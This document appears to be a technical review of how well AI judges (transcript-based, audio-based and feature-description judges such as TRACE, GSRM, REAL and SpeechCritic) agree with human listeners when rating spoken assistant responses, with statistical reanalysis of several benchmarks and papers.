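In one SpeakBench example, a user asks for the alphabet in the deep voice of a film-trailer narrator. One system recites it in a deep, human-like voice. The other has a robotic voice but adds, "This fall, letters will never be the same." The transcript judge and the audio judge chose the robotic response, while TRACE and the human rater chose the deep-voiced one.

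The second dataset, S2S-Arena, includes real-life situations and tests of whether an assistant notices the user's tone. The rule for the overall verdict is stricter here. If either content or delivery is "both bad", the overall verdict is too, because Chandra and colleagues consider a response with the wrong delivery unacceptable however good its words are.

The stricter rule treats a response that loses on content or delivery as having failed, even though it may have lost only because the other response was better. If two responses are both acceptable, but the first has slightly better content and the second slightly better delivery, both count as bad under the rule.

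### Why the researchers relabelled the data

Before testing TRACE, Chandra and colleagues compared a transcript judge with an audio judge on the original human labels. On SpeakBench, the transcript judge matched 59.8% of the labels and the audio judge matched 51.4%. On S2S-Arena, both matched about 79%. They concluded that the original labels gave too much weight to words and that a judge could do well on them without hearing the audio.

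They also objected to how the original labels handled ties. S2S-Arena made raters choose a winner even when both responses were unacceptable. SpeakBench allowed a tie but didn't record whether both responses were good or both were bad. The new labels therefore use the same four options as TRACE. One student relabelled SpeakBench and another S2S-Arena.

The case against the original tie labels is strong, but the 8-point gap between the audio and transcript judges on SpeakBench is weak evidence that those labels give too much weight to words. Only the audio judge's prompt included an instruction to use ties sparingly. A rough calculation from the paper's agreement figures puts ties at about 36% of the original labels, so a judge that never called a tie could agree with at most 64% of them. The gap disappears on S2S-Arena, where the original labels contain no ties.

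Relabelling also changed few winners, as 94% of the SpeakBench pairs with a winner under both the old and new labels kept the same one. If the original raters had seriously neglected delivery, more winners should have changed. The two sets of labels differ mainly in which pairs count as ties.

### Results on the new labels

The table collects the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because chance is 33% for the first two rows, 50% for the third and 25% for the last two.

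| Test and labels | Transcript judge | Audio judge | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Chatbot Arena, readers' votes | 53.1% | 56.1% | not tested |
| SpeakBench, original labels | 59.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
| S2S-Arena, original labels | 78.8% | 78.6% | not tested |
| SpeakBench, new labels | 62.7% | 61.1% | 68.6% |
| S2S-Arena, new labels | 45.9% | 47.5% | 57.0% |

TRACE's leads on the new labels are statistically significant, but on S2S-Arena it scores slightly lower than a judge that always answers "both bad". Such a judge would score 57.6%, because the student gave that label to 181 of the 314 pairs.

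TRACE did better than the other judges on S2S-Arena mainly by rejecting more pairs. When both responses were bad, it picked a winner 49% of the time, compared with 71% for the audio judge and 74% for the transcript judge. When there was a real winner, TRACE found it 74% of the time, compared with 87% for the audio judge and 84% for the transcript judge. It may therefore be the best of the three for filtering out bad responses, but it is the worst for choosing the better of two assistants.

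Much of this depends on the combination rule. When Chandra and colleagues used a majority vote instead, as Manakul and colleagues had, TRACE scored 40% on S2S-Arena and the audio judge scored 37%. On SpeakBench, the rule barely affected TRACE's lead: under majority voting, TRACE scored 66.5% and the audio judge scored 58%.

TRACE's score on S2S-Arena also depends on the emotion classifier. Without the classifier, the score fell from 57% to 42%, below the transcript judge's, so the text judge may have been largely copying the classifier's labels. On SpeakBench, removing the classifier or any other single group of measurements barely changed the overall score.

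TRACE's lead over the transcript judge on SpeakBench is less certain when the text judge is a different model, GPT-4o. TRACE then scored 62.1% and the transcript judge 60.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TRACE's lead over the audio judge, which scored 53.4%, remained large.

No judge assessed delivery well on SpeakBench. TRACE matched the student's delivery labels 40% of the time, the transcript judge 30% and the audio judge 21%. The student marked 77% of the pairs "both bad" for delivery, so a judge that always gave that answer would have beaten all three. The judges evidently rated delivery far more leniently than the student did.

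### Why TRACE beat the human-human figure

For the new SpeakBench labels, TRACE's 68.6% is higher than the human-human agreement of 60%, but this doesn't show that TRACE judges speech better than a person does. A second person rated only a subset of the pairs, and the paper doesn't give the subset's size. All four of the paper's human-human percentages for SpeakBench are consistent with a subset of 50 pairs. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true human-human agreement could easily be higher than TRACE's 68.6%.

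The two people may also have weighed the same qualities differently. They agreed on content for 76% of pairs and on delivery for 82%, but on the overall verdict for only 60%. TRACE always puts content first on SpeakBench, a rule the researchers chose to match the dataset's purpose. If the student who wrote the labels also tended to put content first, TRACE had an advantage that the second person lacked. Even without that advantage, a judge can exceed human-human agreement by making fewer mistakes than the second person.

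### Why the two studies disagree

The audio judge beat the transcript judge on Chatbot Arena, where delivery did not count, but not on SpeakBench, where it did. These audio judges were good at recovering words but poor at assessing delivery. On Chatbot Arena, recovering the words was enough to beat a transcript judge that relied on a small speech recogniser. On SpeakBench, the transcript judge had a much better recogniser, and the audio judge gained little from the sound.

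The studies also handled ties differently, which put the audio judge at a disadvantage on SpeakBench's original labels. On the new labels, where both judges had the same instructions about ties, the gap shrank from 8 points to less than 2. Neither study shows that transcripts or audio are better in general. When the verdict depends on the words, a text judge with a good speech recogniser should do about as well as an audio judge.

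When delivery matters, the choice of model may matter more than the design. On acted emotional clips, the audio judges in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) ranged in accuracy from about 12.5%, which a classifier could reach from the transcript alone, to 68%. Manakul and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so a current audio judge could do considerably better.

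### Cost and delay

Chandra and colleagues' costs for GPT-4o on SpeakBench work out as follows for 1,000 comparisons.

| Design | Cost per 1,000 comparisons | Local processing per response |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | $5.60 | 2.3 seconds |
| Feature-description judge | $8.40 | 3.8 seconds |
| Audio judge | $25 | none |

Audio input accounts for 87% of the audio judge's cost, so the methods that improved Manakul and colleagues' rankings are expensive. Having three judges each process the recordings would raise the cost to about $75. Giving a single judge four worked examples of similar length would raise it to about $110, and using both methods would raise it to about $340. These estimates assume no discount for sending the same examples repeatedly.

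With GPT-4o, replacing a transcript judge with TRACE raised agreement by only 1.5 points and cost another $2.80 per 1,000 comparisons. The extra money is better spent on human labels unless the developer needs verdicts on voice quality or delivery.

An audio judge avoids the local processing time in the table, but neither study reports how long any judge took to reach a verdict. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small text judge, took 1.09 seconds per response. Step-by-step reasoning took about ten times as long without improving agreement with human grading, and left nearly a fifth of responses without a readable verdict.

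The same paper found that removing the transcript from the judge's input lowered agreement from 94% to 90%, even though the grading criteria never mentioned the transcript. The difference is only three or four answers out of 93, but including a transcript adds very little to the cost of a text judge, so there is little reason to leave it out.

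## Agreement with listeners on voice quality and delivery

When two recordings contain the same words, a judge can only compare how they sound. General audio models do this about as well as a single listener on some tasks and barely better than guessing on others. Models trained on listeners' ratings do better on speech that resembles their training data, but they lose much of that advantage on other speech.

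### General models without further training

In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score recordings from four speech models on two tasks. In the first, each model read 20 sentences aloud with detailed style instructions, such as stressing one word, changing pace partway through or sobbing. A score of 1 meant the model said the wrong words, and a 5 meant it said the right words with all of the requested style. In the second, a role-play, each model voiced both characters in 20 scenes, and the score depended on whether the speaking style suited the scene.

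Four people rated each task. The table shows average Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves and not just their order. The last row is calculated from the first using the square-root rule for noisy ratings described earlier.

| Who is compared | Style instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-audio and one person | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and one person | 0.64 | 0.32 |
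| A perfect judge and one person (calculated) | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that Gemini agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This holds for both tasks but is much more meaningful for style instructions, because people barely agreed on role-play. Both judges could exceed human-human agreement there and still fall well short of a perfect judge. The judges also had an advantage because the researchers combined five scores from each judge per recording, which removes some random error, while each person gave only one.

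The judges' scores also contain large errors that can't be seen from the correlations. Listeners and judges said whether each role-play dialogue sounded like a real conversation between two people. Listeners accepted 43% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's dialogues and 95% of real human recordings. GPT-4o-audio, as a judge, accepted 96% and 97%, so it could hardly tell them apart. Gemini was closer to the listeners on GPT-4o-mini-audio's dialogues, accepting 64%, but it accepted only 1% of Step-Audio's dialogues, while listeners accepted 25%.

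### Small differences between assistants

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten voice assistants in conversations of several turns and included human responses for comparison. Crowd workers and three audio judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of responses. The judges agreed well with people when one assistant was much better than the other, but agreement dropped sharply when the two were close. Agreement was more consistent when judges and people instead checked each response against yes-or-no criteria.

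Judges did worst on nonverbal cues. Their correlation with human raters was nearly zero when they worked from recordings, but it often exceeded 0.85 when they instead read transcripts with labels such as "[laughs]". This is good evidence that the judges can assess a laugh once it is labeled, but a developer would still need a reliable way to detect such cues and label them.

The human ranking was uncertain too. Du and colleagues used Elo ratings, in which each comparison changes an assistant's rating by 4 × (result − expected result). On emotion and other vocal cues, the assistants that people ranked first and fourth were 25 points apart. That equals about six wins, and each assistant appeared in only about 100 comparisons. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so a judge that put the top four in another order would not necessarily be wrong.

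The paper's figures don't support its further claim that the judges had stronger length biases than people. People chose the longer response 56.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Gemini, 57.1% for GPT-4o and 58.6% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo. Gemini's preference was clearly weaker than people's, and the differences between people and the other two judges were within the margin of error. Gemini did have a small but statistically significant preference for whichever response came first.

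### Criteria, ties and shared words

In *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested separately several abilities that an overall preference combines. They built 5,175 pairs of clips from existing speech collections and asked which clip better matched a requested style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender. Six people answered 250 of the questions. The correct answers come from the collections' own labels, so the human scores measure accuracy, not agreement between listeners.

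People were right 79% of the time on average, compared with 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of five judges. Gemini nearly matched people on speaking rate (89% versus 91%) and slightly beat them on age. Most of its errors came from pairs where the right answer was a tie, because both clips fitted the request or neither did. The table gives accuracy on pairs with a winner, then on ties.

| Criterion | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
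|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86% / 85% | 79% / 18% | 69% / 4% |
| Emphasis | 95% / 76% | 82% / 19% | 75% / 15% |
| Age | 67% / 39% | 78% / 36% | 61% / 9% |
| Gender | 86% / 75% | 85% / 43% | 65% / 13% |

Gemini could therefore be useful to a developer comparing how well two voices whisper, but having the judge check each clip separately is a better way to find out whether either voice whispers at all.

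Jeon and colleagues also found that Gemini's accuracy on style fell from 84% when both clips had the same words to 37% when the words differed. They conclude that judges rely heavily on the text, but a likelier explanation is that a smaller share of the pairs with matching words were ties. Gemini's overall accuracy on style, 48.5%, implies that about a quarter of the style pairs, or 360, had matching words. About half of all style pairs, 720, were ties, and GPT-4o identified only about 27 of them. If half of the 360 matching pairs had been ties, GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs could not have exceeded 58%, but it was 66%.

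The pairs with matching words therefore contained relatively few ties, and possibly none. If there were none, Gemini's accuracy on pairs with a winner would be 84% when the words matched and about 74% when they differed. GPT-4o's would be higher when the words differed, at about 72% compared with 66%. Different words may still distract some judges, but the effect is much smaller than the paper suggests.

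The order of the clips also affected the judges' choices. Jeon and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, and each of the five judges favoured one position, though not all favoured the same one. Joining the two clips into one file, which had helped GPT-4o-Audio on other tasks, made no substantial difference.

### One listener or a consensus

The same judge can look better or worse depending on how researchers combine the human labels. *DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare computer-generated performances of scripts with the original recordings, which came mostly from podcasts, films and television. The judge and the human raters each chose the generated version, the original or a tie. Agreement was scored as 1 if the verdicts matched, 0 if they favored opposite versions, and 0.5 if only one side chose a tie.

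| Criterion | Agreement with single raters | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Following delivery instructions | 65% | 66% |
| Rhythm and fluency of each line | 66% | 68% |
| Expressive delivery | 66% | 72% |
| Natural interaction | 73% | 82% |
| Fluency across the scene | 69% | 77% |
| Immersion in the scene | 69% | 76% |

The consensus was the most common human verdict, provided that at least two raters chose it. Using the consensus removes some individual raters' mistakes, but it also makes the test easier by dropping cases where no two raters agreed. Agreement on following instructions hardly changed, so individual mistakes probably explain little of the judge's disagreement with people on that criterion. Each criterion had only 38 to 69 consensus cases, so each consensus figure could be off by about 10 points.

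Partial credit also makes these figures higher than ordinary percent agreement. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 1 on every human tie and 0.5 on every other comparison. If people called ties 30% of the time, that judge would score 65%, the same as Gemini's lowest figure.

SeedAudio, the benchmark's best system on immersion in Chinese scenes, had a 76% win rate against the original recordings, counting ties as half a win. The judge's agreement with listeners on 42 consensus cases, spread across different systems, is weak evidence that listeners would also prefer the generated scenes.

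### Rankings of speech systems

Judges agree with people more closely on rankings of systems, as they do for text. *SpeechRole* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score voice systems that answered in character, and three experts from the research team rated half of the responses. The Spearman correlation between Gemini's ranking and the experts' ranking was 0.67 to 0.98 in English and 0.64 to 0.96 in Chinese, depending on the criterion.

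These ranges come from only eight systems in English and seven in Chinese, so they are less informative than they look. On whether a character's pitch, stress and intonation stayed consistent, the judge ranked 27 of 28 pairs of English systems in the same order as the experts, but only 15 of 21 pairs of Chinese systems. To be statistically significant, a correlation must be at least about 0.74 with eight systems or 0.79 with seven. Two of the eight English correlations and five of the eight Chinese ones are not significant.

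*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) reports even higher correlations for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English, based on human ratings of 416 pairs. But it ranked only five systems, so 0.90 means that the judge and the raters disagreed only on the order of two neighbouring systems. The systems' scores were also far apart, ranging from 14 to 65 out of 100 in English. The result supports using this judge to separate very different systems, but not to choose between two good ones.

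### Predictors of opinion scores

Before general audio models existed, researchers trained smaller networks to predict a recording's mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' quality ratings. These networks need little compute and can outperform a general audio judge on recordings similar to their training data, as MOSANET+ did, but they are much less reliable on conversations.

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) compares two such predictors, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, with newer judges. Its main dataset has 6,579 synthetic dialogues, each rated by about seven people on how human it sounded. A second set of 490 dialogues, from a different system that can listen and speak at the same time, tests the judges on unfamiliar speech. The table shows correlations with the listeners' average score.

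| Judge | Familiar system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOSv2 | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| NISQA | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given five rated examples | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Best model trained to output only a score | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GSRM, trained to write reasons and then scores | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The negative values mean that the older predictors tended to give higher scores to dialogues that people found less human, possibly because they learned to reward clean, steady speech, whereas breaths and hesitations can make a conversation sound real. *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* also found low and sometimes negative correlations for existing predictors on two-speaker conversations.

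Shen and colleagues say that GSRM approaches human consistency, which they measure as the correlation of 0.53 between two random halves of the listeners. They treat this as an upper bound, but they compare GSRM with the average of all the listeners, not half of them. By the averaging formula given earlier, the full average has a reliability of about 0.69, so a perfect judge would correlate with it at 0.83. One additional listener would correlate with it at roughly 0.42 to 0.47. GSRM is therefore about as good as one more listener, which is useful but far below the limit of 0.83.

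### How a judge learns from listeners

Judges are trained on either ratings of single clips, as in GSRM, or choices between two clips. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human feedback on 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips in several languages and styles, mainly on which clip sounded more natural. In *SpeechLLM-as-Judges*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues assembled 32,207 multilingual clips for training judges that explain their assessments.

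A scalar reward model turns each clip into one number, *s*. If it learns from pairs, training usually adjusts the numbers to make the listeners' choices as likely as possible under this formula:

chance that listeners prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of listeners will prefer A. A single score is quick and easy to use in training another model, but it doesn't show whether a clip lost because of its rhythm, its accent or a click in the recording.

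A generative reward model instead writes an analysis before giving its verdict or score. To create training examples for GSRM, a program measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel. GPT-4o turned the measurements into notes on each utterance, then wrote an assessment leading to the scores listeners had given. A smaller audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, learned to produce the notes, assessment and scores from the recording alone.

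Learning to write the analysis seems to improve the scores. The same model trained to give scores without it reached correlations of only 0.22 on the familiar system and 0.25 on the new one. GSRM also averages 16 attempts at each score, which may explain some of the difference. In a better-controlled test, removing only the notes on individual utterances from the training examples lowered the correlation on the new system by about 0.08. Removing pitch information lowered it by more than 0.12.

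The best evidence for GSRM comes from using it to train a voice assistant. Shen and colleagues rewarded the assistant for responses that GSRM scored highly, then asked people to compare it with the original version. People found the trained version more natural on 82% of prompts and the original more natural on 12%. A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training, so a large gain with listeners is stronger evidence than a correlation with human ratings.

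GSRM's written reasons are less trustworthy than its scores, because GPT-4o generated the example assessments to fit scores it was given. The listeners might have given quite different reasons.

### What training adds

In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the reasons more closely to the recording. They took pairs from SpeechJudge's data and had two audio models analyse each pair separately. A third program located every character of the Chinese text in the recording. A text model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then compared the analyses and generated follow-up questions about disputed moments, such as whether a pause fell in the wrong place. The researchers kept only reports whose final preference matched the human label, which left 11,947 pairs for training. Because this filter checks only the final preference, the reasons in a report can still be wrong.

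The researchers tested the resulting judge on two sets of Chinese speech. The standard set has 400 pairs from SpeechJudge's benchmark, many with obvious faults. The fine-grained set has 207 pairs from four strong speech systems that were not in the training data. These pairs differ mostly in pauses, emphasis and tone. Ten people compared each fine-grained pair, and the researchers kept only pairs where at least seven agreed.

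| Judge | Standard set | Fine-grained set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni (general) | 79.8% | 67.6% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 79.8% | 67.3% | 13 |
| MiMo-Audio (REAL's base model) | 68.4% | 54.0% | 14 |
| UniSRM (trained on speech quality) | 80.8% | 63.3% | 17 |
| REAL | 84.4% | 65.4% | 19 |
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% | 25 |

Training raised the base model's accuracy by 16 points on the standard set and 11 on the fine-grained set. REAL still did no better than the two general models on the fine-grained set, where the margin of error is about 6 points either way. So the main gain for a developer is that a smaller model can come close to the best general models.

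On the fine-grained set, none of the judges agreed with the listeners as often as a typical listener did. At least seven of the ten listeners agreed on every pair, so on average a listener matched the majority of the other nine at least 70% of the time. New listeners might agree somewhat less, since the researchers selected the pairs on which these ten happened to agree.

Choosing the clip with fewer speech recognition errors matched people's choices on only 7% of the fine-grained pairs. The clips had so few errors that most pairs were probably tied on this measure, and a tie apparently counted as a wrong answer, so the low figure doesn't mean that people preferred worse pronunciation.

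### Training with few human labels

*SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used only 315 human comparisons to build a judge for dubbing, while REAL and SpeechJudge depend on thousands. The judge takes a line in English and two Japanese versions, compares the versions on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, then chooses a winner. Three native Japanese speakers judged each pair.

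Gemini 3.1 Pro was a poor source of training labels by itself because it rarely called a tie. People called ties in 55% of their verdicts on the separate qualities, and Gemini in 20%. The researchers therefore used the human labels to find acoustic measurements that predict people's verdicts. For timing, for example, they measured how far each version's length and rhythm differed from the original. A statistical model converted the difference between the two versions into the chances that people would choose the first, the second or a tie. Gemini received these chances as hints along with the audio, and could ignore them.

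With the hints, Gemini agreed better with human raters on the separate qualities and its tie rates were closer to theirs, but it was no more accurate in picking the overall winner. Gemini received no hint about audio faults because no measurement predicted the human verdicts on them better than the base rates did.

Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 new pairs, which the researchers used to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The best version picked the listeners' overall winner 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Gemini without hints. The test had 290 pairs, so that difference could easily be chance. The gain was clearer on the separate qualities, where the trained model scored 53 and Gemini 42 on a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. Training on about 8,000 pairs worked better than training on all of them.

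Huo and colleagues report that an individual listener agrees with the majority 85.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the judge. The listener figure is inflated because each listener's own vote is part of the majority. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 59% of the pairs had a unanimous verdict, so any two listeners agreed about 72% of the time. A fourth listener would then match the majority roughly 72% to 79% of the time, depending on whether disagreements are concentrated on pairs that split listeners evenly or spread across all pairs. The judge is close to human performance by that standard.

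The judge's explanations were less reliable than they sounded. One version of the judge produced longer explanations that listeners preferred, often because they seemed better supported by the audio. This preference appeared mainly when the judge was wrong about one of the qualities or the overall winner. Reviewers should therefore listen to the clips before reading the explanation.

### Why agreement falls on close pairs

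When two clips are similar in quality, the listener and the judge both become less consistent, and the effects multiply. If a listener picks the better clip with probability *p*, a judge does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)(*q* − 1/2)

The table shows what happens when a judge and every listener have the same chance of picking the better clip.

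| Chance of picking the better clip | Judge agrees with one listener | Judge agrees with the majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 79% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% |
| 60% | 52% | 55% |

If the judge and the listener each identify the better clip 60% of the time, they agree barely more often than chance. Using more listeners makes the human label more accurate but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the clips are equal in quality, no number of listeners will produce a meaningful winner.

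SpeechCritic shows the same pattern. Its best version matched the majority on 86% of pairs where all three listeners agreed, but on only 57% where they split two to one. The labels explain part of the difference, since a two-to-one majority is more likely to change with a new panel. Reinforcement learning improved the judge mainly on the unanimous pairs, perhaps because it could learn little from the split ones.

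As speech systems improve, more comparisons will be close. A judge's agreement with listeners can therefore fall from one year to the next even if the judge hasn't changed. Developers should report agreement separately for clear and close pairs, and let both listeners and judges declare a tie.

### New systems, languages and questions

The drop between REAL's two test sets comes from both harder pairs and unfamiliar speech. The general models had no special training on SpeechJudge's data, so their loss of 12 to 13 points mostly reflects the harder pairs. REAL lost 19 points and SpeechJudge lost 25, so about 6 to 13 points of their losses may be due to the change in speech systems and voices. This estimate is uncertain because the fine-grained set is small.

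Even with this loss, REAL ranked the four new systems in the same order as people did. But it underestimated one system's win rate by 15 points and overestimated another's by 13, which made the systems look more alike than they were, as random mistakes do. The ranking may be good enough to choose which systems to test with listeners, but the win rates can't replace the listening test.

GSRM did at least as well on the new speech system as on the familiar one, while the best score-only model did much worse. This is encouraging evidence for judges that write an analysis. However, the models also differed in design and earlier training, and both speech systems came from the same company.

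SpeechCritic transferred well between Japanese and Spanish. A version trained only on Japanese picked the listeners' winner on 65.9% of Spanish pairs, compared with 66.0% for a version trained on Spanish. The Spanish version scored 70.9% on Japanese pairs, compared with 69.5% for the Japanese version. Both sets involved comparing dubbed lines with an English original, so the result doesn't show that a judge would transfer to a different task in another language.

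A judge's agreement with listeners can fall more when the question changes than when the language does. SpeechJudge learned to pick the more natural voice, which is of little use for judging, for example, which voice sounds older. On Jeon and colleagues' tests of style, rate, emphasis, age and gender, it averaged 34% accuracy, slightly below the 37% expected from random answers. It almost never called a tie, so it got nearly all the tied pairs wrong. On pairs with a winner, it was right 63% of the time for style and emphasis, but only 48% for age. It also strongly favoured the second clip, with accuracy 29 points higher when the right answer came second.

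## Tests of whether audio judges use what they hear

A judge can agree with listeners about a voice without using its sound. Suppose listeners compare 100 pairs of responses and always choose the warmer voice, and in 85 of the pairs that response also has the kinder words. A judge that uses only the words will agree with the listeners 85% of the time and get the other 15 pairs wrong. Only those 15 pairs test whether a judge can detect warmth in a voice.

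Controlled experiments like those on text judges can show what an audio judge's verdict depends on. A verdict about tone should change when only the tone of voice changes, but no verdict should change just because the clips are in a different order or someone has added a false label.

### The same words in a different tone

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) had a speech synthesiser say each of 189 short user messages with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness. A language model wrote a reply to suit each version without naming the emotion.

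In the native task, which resembles ordinary judging, the judge hears one version of the message and both replies, then picks the reply that fits. The researchers ask about each version separately. A judge that ignores the voice has no reason to answer the two questions differently, so it gets one right and one wrong. More generally,

accuracy = 1/2 + (share of messages with both right − share with both wrong) / 2

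In the matching task, the judge hears both versions and both replies and has to match each reply to its version. Chance accuracy is again 50%. The task shows whether the judge can detect the difference between the versions, but it isn't useful for evaluating a real assistant, because a real user says something only one way.

Two further tests separate recognizing an emotion from choosing a suitable reply. In the first, the judge chooses which of two named emotions it hears. In the second, it receives a transcript and the correct emotion in writing, then chooses the better reply. The table shows accuracy for judges prompted to focus only on tone of voice.

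| Judge | Native task | Matching task | Naming the emotion | Choosing a reply when told the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 76.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 96.6% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4% | 53.6% | 67.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 92.6% |

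GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models scored between 47% and 55% on the native task. Without the instruction about tone, no judge exceeded 55.2%.

Some of the gap between the native and matching tasks is expected, because two recordings carry more information than one. In the standard model of noisy perception, a listener's accuracy is Φ(*d*/2) from one recording and Φ(*d*/√2) from two, where *d* is the strength of the cue relative to the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% with two recordings, so the model predicts that it should score about 83% with one. It scored 65%, so the second recording explains only about 8 points of the 26-point gap.

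The other tests suggest that Gemini 3 Pro lost the rest of its accuracy in combining its two skills. If it had combined them without loss, it would have scored about 75% on the native task. When Miller and colleagues had it name the emotion first and then judge a transcript labeled with its answer, it scored 74%. The same two-step method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 78%. The method is a promising remedy, but its first step offered only two emotions, one of them correct, and a real evaluation has no such shortlist.

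GPT-4o had a more basic problem. It chose good replies when it knew the emotion but could barely tell the emotions apart.

Miller and colleagues count "Potemkin" failures, the items on which a judge passes both skill tests but fails the native task. Gemini 3 Pro failed 26% of the items on which it had passed both tests. Some of these failures are due to luck, since a judge that guesses between two emotions is right half the time. If Gemini recognised the emotion on 53% of items and guessed on the rest, about 31% of its correct answers were lucky. Guessing again on those items in the native task would produce a failure rate of about 15%. The drop in overall accuracy from 75% to 65% is better evidence that the judge fails to combine its skills.

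### What the human scores mean

Seven students and one of the researchers also did the native task. Their median accuracy was 63%. The students ranged from 54% to 72%, and the researcher got all 25 of their items right. The best judge was about as accurate as a typical student.

This makes the judges' low scores hard to interpret. The correct answer is the reply that suits the emotion the researchers requested from the synthesiser, but the students often didn't choose it. Some emotions may have been unclear, or some replies may have suited both versions. The high matching scores show that the recordings differ in a way a judge can detect. But people did not try the matching task, so it is unknown whether they would improve as much as Gemini did.

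Synthetic speech does not seem to be the cause, because replacing it with recordings by human actors produced nearly the same pattern of successes and failures for each judge. This check is limited, since the researchers had found that the actors often didn't convey the emotions clearly and had left their recordings out of the main test for that reason.

Even when a test keeps the words fixed, other differences between items can affect a judge's score. In Jeon and colleagues' test of emphasis, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44% when two clips had the same words and 56% when the words differed. They attribute this gap to difficulty hearing stress on a single word, but a difference in the share of ties between the two sets could explain it, as it could for their style results. To produce the emphasis gap, ties would have to make up about 62% of the same-word pairs and 41% of the others. Miller and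 colleagues' test avoids this problem because every item has one right answer.

### When the user's mood changes

The second part of Miller and colleagues' audit uses 500 pairs of longer conversations, averaging about ten turns. Both conversations in a pair have the same words, but the user becomes upset at a different point in each, which changes what the assistant should apologise for.

In one example, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find any. They move on to hotels, and the assistant gives a vague answer about whether a guest house has clean bathrooms. In one version the user sounds frazzled once the seafood search fails, while in the other the user sounds cheerful until the answer about bathrooms. The judge chooses between an apology for the seafood and an apology for the bathrooms.

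People had a median accuracy of 90% on this task, with a range of 88% to 94%. Every judge was near chance, between 48% and 55%, even when the prompt explained that the user's emotion changes and that the reply should address the cause. The human participants could also read a transcript, but five of the judges were still only 48% to 56% accurate when given the same transcript. Scoring each reply separately didn't help either.

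This is much stronger evidence against the judges than the single-turn result, because people agreed on the right answers. Failure to hear emotion explains only part of the judges' errors. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 89% of the user's turns correctly when choosing between two emotions. When given the correct emotion for every turn in writing, it still chose the right reply only 70% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52% of the time. Even with perfect emotion detection, these judges would therefore remain well behind people.

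Gemini 3 Pro scored 78% on an earlier version of the test, in which the emotion in the user's last turn was enough to choose the reply, so long conversations aren't the whole problem either. The harder step seems to be connecting the change in the user's mood with what the assistant had just done.

### Wrong labels in a written description

A feature-description judge depends on the programs that describe the recording. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of those programs is wrong. Six judges chose the emotion in each of 240 acted clips from eight options. Some received a written description of the clip, with a transcript, acoustic measurements in words ("mean pitch is high") and sometimes a classifier's emotion label.

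| Judge | Recording only | Description without a label | Description with the classifier's label | Recording and description with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 13% | 80% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 35% | 13% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 29% | 19% | 80% | 0% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 16% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 13% | 14% | 69% | 5% |

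GPT-Audio doesn't accept text alone, so GPT-4o took its place in the two middle columns.

Given a wrong label, five of the six judges fell to 10% accuracy or below, although they also had the recording. Given the classifier's label, five judges scored 80%, the same accuracy as the classifier, so they seem to have copied its mistakes along with its correct answers.

The classifier was more accurate than any of the judges, so a judge that copied it did better than one that relied on the recording. But a judge that copies may miss the classifier's errors, for example on an accent or a recording condition that the classifier handles badly.

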